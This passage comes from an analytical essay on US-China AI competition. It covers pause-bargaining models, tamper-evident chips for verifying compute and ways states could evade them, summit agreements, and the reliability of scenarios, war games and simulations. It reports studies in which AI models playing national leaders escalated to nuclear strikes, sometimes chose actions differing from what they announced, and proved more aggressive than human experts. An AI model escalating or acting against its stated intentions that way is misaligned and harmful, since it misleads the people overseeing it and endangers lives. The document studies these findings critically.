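|---|---|
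| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Can't start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Can't start |

The payoffs are invented, as Gan says, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking window is more robust, since it appeared in every variant where a pause could start.

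The model also assumes that being overtaken for a while is a serious loss. In the main example, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would get ahead, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting. The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 80 percent, as in Gan's simulations, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows this. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, so with these risks the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

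Limiting the growth of compute itself would keep an agreement from weakening over time, but countries would give up much more, because the same chips run the AI that does ordinary work. A pause in research alone lets companies keep using existing models, so one country could still automate much faster than the other while both complied.

### Chips that report on themselves

Inspections in Gan's model cost only money, but real ones could also reveal how a country trains its AI models, which its rival would like to learn. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building inspection into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor would sign statements about the chip's work, and many such processors could combine their statements into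 one. A government could then prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its signing key and could also permanently disable the chip.

The same hardware could either report how it is used or enforce rules on its use. A reporting chip lets its owner prove what the chip did, and other governments decide how to respond. An enforcing chip blocks work that breaks the rules, such as a training run without the required approval of several governments.

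Each side would have to trust several things:

- The design has no hidden way in. Petrie and colleagues want it to be open to everyone, with experts from both sides taking sample chips apart to check them.
- The factories build what the design says, so both sides would have to watch the supply chain.
- Nobody has a large stock of ordinary chips elsewhere. This still takes inspections, chip registers and spies.
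- Whoever controls the updates won't abuse them. The chips could stop working unless they received new software every few months, and a government that could withhold the software would have a chokepoint stronger than any export ban.

Requiring several rival states to sign each update would reduce the last danger. A system that only reports would remove most of that danger, so it seems much easier for China to accept on American-designed chips.

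Petrie and colleagues estimate that an agreement of this kind could be stable if a state that broke it would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, racing would carry at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and winning would be worth less than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives about the same limits. If losing is worth nothing, breaking the agreement at these limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it.

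The main difficulty is that the technology could take several years to develop. It also can't detect whether someone is looking for a software flaw to fix it or to exploit it. A country that makes its own chips could leave gradually by producing ones without the device. Petrie and colleagues hoped that American export rules would create early demand. They pointed to the January 2025 framework, which made secure data centres a condition for some foreign buyers, but Washington has since rescinded that framework.

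Cheap, private monitoring matters most between close rivals. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader can't join a pause if monitoring costs the normal amount, but it can if monitoring costs half as much.

### Buying off the follower

A leader could also give the follower a share of the gains that it can't take back later. The bargaining model shows how large that share must be. With the earlier figures (a 60 percent chance of winning, 30 percent of the benefit destroyed and a weight of 0.9 on the future), war is worth 0.42 to the declining state. If it gets everything this year and a guaranteed share g in every later year, peace is worth

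0.1 + 0.9g

This reaches 0.42 when g is about 0.36. A state guaranteed 36 percent of the benefit would never prefer war, however much power it lost. A much smaller guarantee may have no effect, because the leader can count that guarantee towards what it would have had to offer anyway.

Access to AI is only guaranteed if the leader can't switch it off, which rules out a subscription. Chips on the follower's own soil would meet this condition, but the follower could use them to train a rival model. Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the leader's model runs on sealed chips that the follower controls. The follower could use the model privately and permanently, and the leader would know that nobody could copy it or remove its safeguards. But the model would become outdated, and the follower would have no guarantee of access to newer ones.

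Gan's model suggests that a follower with a bigger stake is easier to deter. If the leader expects 55 percent of control over the future instead of half, a pause can last only until month 10.8. At 45 percent, it can last until month 25.7. Access could also shorten a pause by making distillation easier. Halving the spread of ideas from the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, a larger effect than halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, so anything that speeds that spread would help the follower catch up sooner.

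Sharing would probably reassure a follower worried about its economy more than a pause would. But it requires more from the leader, and the United States, the current leader, has refused. After the September summit, President Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

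### What the United States and China have agreed

At that summit, in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and promises the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November".

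The accounts of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ more. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Chinese state media reported that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI safety risks so that AI always stays under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this appeared in no written statement after the talks. The American account describes a more specific commitment than the Chinese one, but neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

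| What the proposals require | Where the two governments stand |
|---|---|
| Both prefer a joint pause to a race | Trump says the United States won't put on the brakes |
| A way to detect secret work | The incident channel depends on each side reporting its own problems |
| A high cost for breaking a promise | The military understanding isn't in writing |
| Promises that outlast a government | An earlier channel ended when the US government changed |
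| Verified safety research on both sides | Bessent wants to share testing practices, without verification so far |
| A guaranteed share of the gains | The United States refuses |

The earlier channel opened in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, as the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That period also produced a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, later in 2024, that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel didn't survive the change of administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The present talks also depend heavily on two people, Xi and Trump, and Trump has two years left in office. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best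 option to contain chip row* reports Trump telling Xi that there would be no problems "as long as you and I are in charge of things".

The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating an accident as an attack. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for when to tell each other. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so the channel works best if each side can check some of what the other says.

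Trump's confidence in the American lead could be a reason to negotiate now. In Gan's model, a longer lead makes a pause safer for the leader because the follower takes longer to catch up. If the lead is closer to the seven months that Epoch AI estimates, or if China's chip production catches up, the leader has less time to respond to cheating. The two governments may not want a pause until they are so close that it would hold only with very cheap monitoring. Petrie and colleagues recommend starting work on the chips years before anyone needs them, which the two countries could do without first agreeing to slow down.

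## How far can models, war games and scenarios be trusted?

No country has automated most of its work, and no two governments have gone to war over AI, so researchers studying whether either might happen have no real cases to examine. Gan's 18.9-month pause and RAND's hundredfold income gaps were calculated from equations. Other researchers write fictional scenarios, run war games in which officials manage an invented crisis, draw diagrams of causes, or use AI models to simulate leaders' decisions.

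| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | The writers' beliefs about each actor | One detailed path, or a handful | An actor who would do better by behaving differently, or a dated event that doesn't happen |
| Game with human players | A script, rules and the players' own beliefs | Decisions and the arguments for them | New groups who decide differently on the same script |
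| Causal diagram | Which things the authors think affect which | Loops and pressure points, without numbers | A missing link, or data showing that a link is weak |
| Numerical simulation | Equations and a range for each unknown | The share of runs that end each way | Measurements outside the ranges |
| Tournament of AI models | Prompts, scoring rules and the models' training text | Moves and written reasons | Results that vanish when the prompts change |

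### Written scenarios

Plan A, the joint American and Chinese pause, comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, which calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement, and the deal delays it to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country does what its incentives suggest. The scenario therefore predicts how China would act but shows how its writers wish the United States would act.

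Plan A considers what happens if economies grow at different speeds. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. If they start equal, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years and "could easily crush its rival". Under Plan A, the two governments prevent this by confining AI-assisted growth to special zones that both monitor. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, add that countries limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading the allowances. The proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs.

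In the bargaining model of war, the result here depends on the ratio between the two economies. An economy growing by 150 percent a year gains 25 percent a year on one growing by 100 percent, the same as one growing by 27.5 percent gains on one growing by 2 percent. The slower country's share of their combined output falls by 5.6 points in the first year. That drop exceeds the 2.9-point threshold at which the more patient government in the earlier example would fight, but not the less patient government's threshold of about 10 points.

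A shared ceiling on growth helps only if both countries want to grow as fast as it allows. If one protected its workers and grew by 2 percent a year while the other doubled its output every year, the first country's size relative to the other's would almost halve each year, even though both had kept to the ceiling.

Writing the story did improve the plan. The authors noticed that the early agreement they wanted needed verification technology that didn't exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends this method, in which writers keep asking what happens next and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. One reader objected that President Trump's tariffs and chip policies don't follow any country's interests consistently, and the reversals over the H200 chip support this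 objection.

The project also accepts that detail can mislead. A storyteller has to pick one path and can't write that something happens "with 38% probability". People rate events as more likely once they can picture them. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only an 11 percent chance of happening.

Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts their individual estimates at 3 to 15 percent and adds that they see a 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously damaged within ten years. Using the widest range, 3 to 20 percent, the chance that the agreement happens and gets through its first decade without collapsing or being seriously damaged is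 about 2 to 10 percent.

Friedman's main complaint is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change on which the policy depends. He argues that in Plan A the United States suddenly commands its industry as China does, while China becomes as open to auditors as the United States. The plan also seems too optimistic about inspection. Alexander says Plan A expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, whereas ChinaTalk's high estimate of China's compute was more than twice its low estimate. Cooperating governments could count chips far better than outside analysts, but nobody has shown that they could find 98.5 percent of them.

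Other organisations write several scenarios at once. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) announced a set of eight worlds after AGI, which differ in how centralised AGI development is and in the geopolitical outcome. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) bases its five scenarios, each with two endings, on whether AI research automates itself quickly and whether one actor dominates it. CFG's scenarios are easier to test, because a reader can watch which conditions come about and check whether the predicted outcomes follow. RAND's set uses the outcome as one of its categories, so it shows what could happen but not what would cause it.

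A set of scenarios can also leave out most of the possibilities. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five stories, though even two possible outcomes for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations. The office deliberately left out any British policy response so that officials could test their own policies against each story. The stories are therefore useful for comparing automation policies, but they don't predict what Britain would do. Anthropic wrote only two scenarios for 2028, while arguing for tighter chip controls. With so few, an author can easily make a favoured policy look like the difference between success and failure.

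### Games with human players

RAND's "Day After" games start in the middle of an AI crisis. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, and recommend what the government should do. RAND also uses the games to help the government prepare. Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that his team had played 52 two-hour games on nine scenarios. These took more than 1,400 person-hours, or about 13 people a game. RAND has now run hundreds of games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

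The clearest result is that players' advice depended on their beliefs about AGI. In games described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is most likely when leaders expect a lasting benefit from being first, but the games don't show that such a benefit exists. Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

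The players in these games form one government's committee, so the organisers have to supply the other side's moves. Such a game can show how officials reason under pressure, but not how fear builds between two governments as each reacts to the other. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games of the same kind in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each country. In Intelligence Rising, which grew out of a free-form exercise in 2018, players represent rival states and AI companies, so a race can develop between them. But the published lessons from four years of play come from its three lead facilitators, who helped to shape the games they observed.

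The number of games limits what they can show about rare events. Spread evenly over nine scenarios, 52 games come to about six each. If groups of players would order an attack 39 percent of the time, six games would still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing no attack. Repeating the same script with different officials would reduce this uncertainty, though people may act differently in a game than in a real conflict.

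A two-hour crisis is also a poor setting for studying automation policy, whose effects build up over years. A better game would simulate ten years, with one team playing a government that automates quickly and another playing one that protects jobs, each with its own voters and budget. The teams could tax, trade, redistribute or attack. If they rarely fought unless the organisers added a sudden military breakthrough, that would be evidence that slow economic divergence alone isn't very dangerous.

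### Diagrams of causes

System dynamics is a method for studying how quantities affect one another through feedback loops and delays. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, use it to model how far a country controls its own AI. They start with a cabinet of AI servers, which needs chips, electricity and water, then add cabinets up into data centres and national totals. A shortage prompts investment, but new capacity arrives late, so a country with plenty of chips may stall while it waits for power. Each of two rivals can either expand its own supply or damage the other's.

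Clancy and Naugle's diagram has no numbers attached yet, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is or which shortage would come first. They plan to turn it into a simulation. They start from the premise that AI becomes an instrument of national power and leads to strategic competition, which may involve military measures. The diagram helps to identify what a rival could target, but it isn't evidence that the rivalry will happen, because they assumed it.

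Scenarios of attacks on data centres have a real case to draw on. On 1 March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. A month later Iran threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but didn't carry out the threat. These events show that data centres are vulnerable to cheap drones, though Iran was already fighting the United States.

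The diagram leaves out automation policy, which would change some of its loops. A country that protected jobs would probably need less compute, so it would have fewer data centres to lose and a rival would gain less by attacking them. It might also have less money for defence. We would need numbers to tell which effect is stronger. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models how growth, welfare and economic power in different countries would change if automation sped up tenfold or more. A separate theory of war would still be needed to work out how those shifts in power affect the risk of conflict.

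### AI models as leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with three AI models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and sometimes an accident made a nuclear move more extreme than the model had chosen.

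At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Three moves reached all-out nuclear war, two of them by accident. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Deadlines greatly changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, and won six of eight with one.

In some scenarios, a rising power challenged a declining one. Payne found preventive reasoning, the argument that a state should act before the balance shifts against it, in every such game, and he counts this as support for power transition theory. There were at most six of these games, because at least three of the nine games without a deadline used a different scenario.

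The larger problem is that the models' reasoning comes from their training text, which includes histories of 1914, commentary on Thucydides and decades of writing about rising and declining powers. A model trained on this material can produce the argument for preventive war whether or not real leaders think that way, so its output is not independent evidence that they do.

The prompts encouraged preventive reasoning by warning the declining power that appearing weak would accelerate its decline and telling the rising power that this was its moment. Claude cited an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne replies that the models behaved very differently after reading the same prompts, and kept their habits when they changed sides. This is good evidence that the prompts alone didn't determine how far the models escalated, but the prompts could still explain the preventive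 reasoning, which appeared every time.

The rules also favoured escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and a large enough gain won the game. In Fearon's account of war, both sides lose something by fighting and could agree beforehand on how to divide the prize. A tournament that rewards escalation can't test why states fail to reach that agreement.

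A more useful version would drop the labels "rising" and "declining", let the two sides trade or share what they were disputing, and vary the size of the shift. In the main example of the bargaining model, the declining state should accept a loss of 5 points but fight over a loss of 20. If the AI leaders recommended war in both cases, they would probably be repeating a familiar story. If they switched to war at a loss of about 9 points, their choices would at least reflect the costs. Researchers would still need to compare those choices with people's. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

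### Which way forecasts have missed

Claims about AI progress can be checked later, and predictions that it was about to stall have done badly so far. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo points out that every barrier that was supposed to stop deep learning, the method behind today's AI, fell within a couple of years. His median forecast, that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, can be checked the same way. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander credits the project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, with foreseeing how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. Kokotajlo and Alexander both worked on that scenario and chose which predictions to mention, so their examples are weaker evidence than an independent score of many forecasts would be.

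Still, the failed predictions that AI progress would stall are a reason not to dismiss a scenario just because its AI improves quickly. They are less useful for judging the risk of conflict, which depends on the gap between countries. Recent estimates still put Chinese models roughly seven months behind American ones, and the ratio between AI use in rich and poor countries has hardly moved since late 2025. Forecasters could therefore be roughly right about which countries are ahead even if they were badly wrong about the technology.

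Underestimating AI's effect on growth makes war more likely only if the country that automates faster exceeds its growth forecast by more than the other country does. Suppose countries A and B are forecast to grow 8 and 2 percent. If both grow 10 percentage points faster than forecast, B's share of their combined output falls by 1.3 points in the first year, slightly less than the 1.4 in the original example. If both grow three times as fast as forecast, B's share falls by 3.9 points, which is enough for the more patient government to attack.

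### A test for any scenario

Five questions are enough to find most of the weak points in a scenario about AI and conflict:

1. **Did the authors put the conflict in?** Take out the assumption that the countries are rivals and see whether anything in the story still makes them fight. In Clancy and Naugle's diagram, nothing does.
2. **Does anyone act against their own interests?** A government may do so, but the authors should explain why. Plan A depends on the United States choosing well.
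3. **Would a different automation policy change the ending?** Let one country protect jobs, or share the income more widely. If the ending stays the same, the story is about something else, such as a military breakthrough.
4. **How many things have to go right, or wrong?** Give each step a probability and multiply them, allowing for steps that make later ones more likely.
5. **What would the authors accept as evidence against it?** The best answer is something that an outsider could observe by a stated date. A scenario that fits every possible outcome can't help a government choose between policies.
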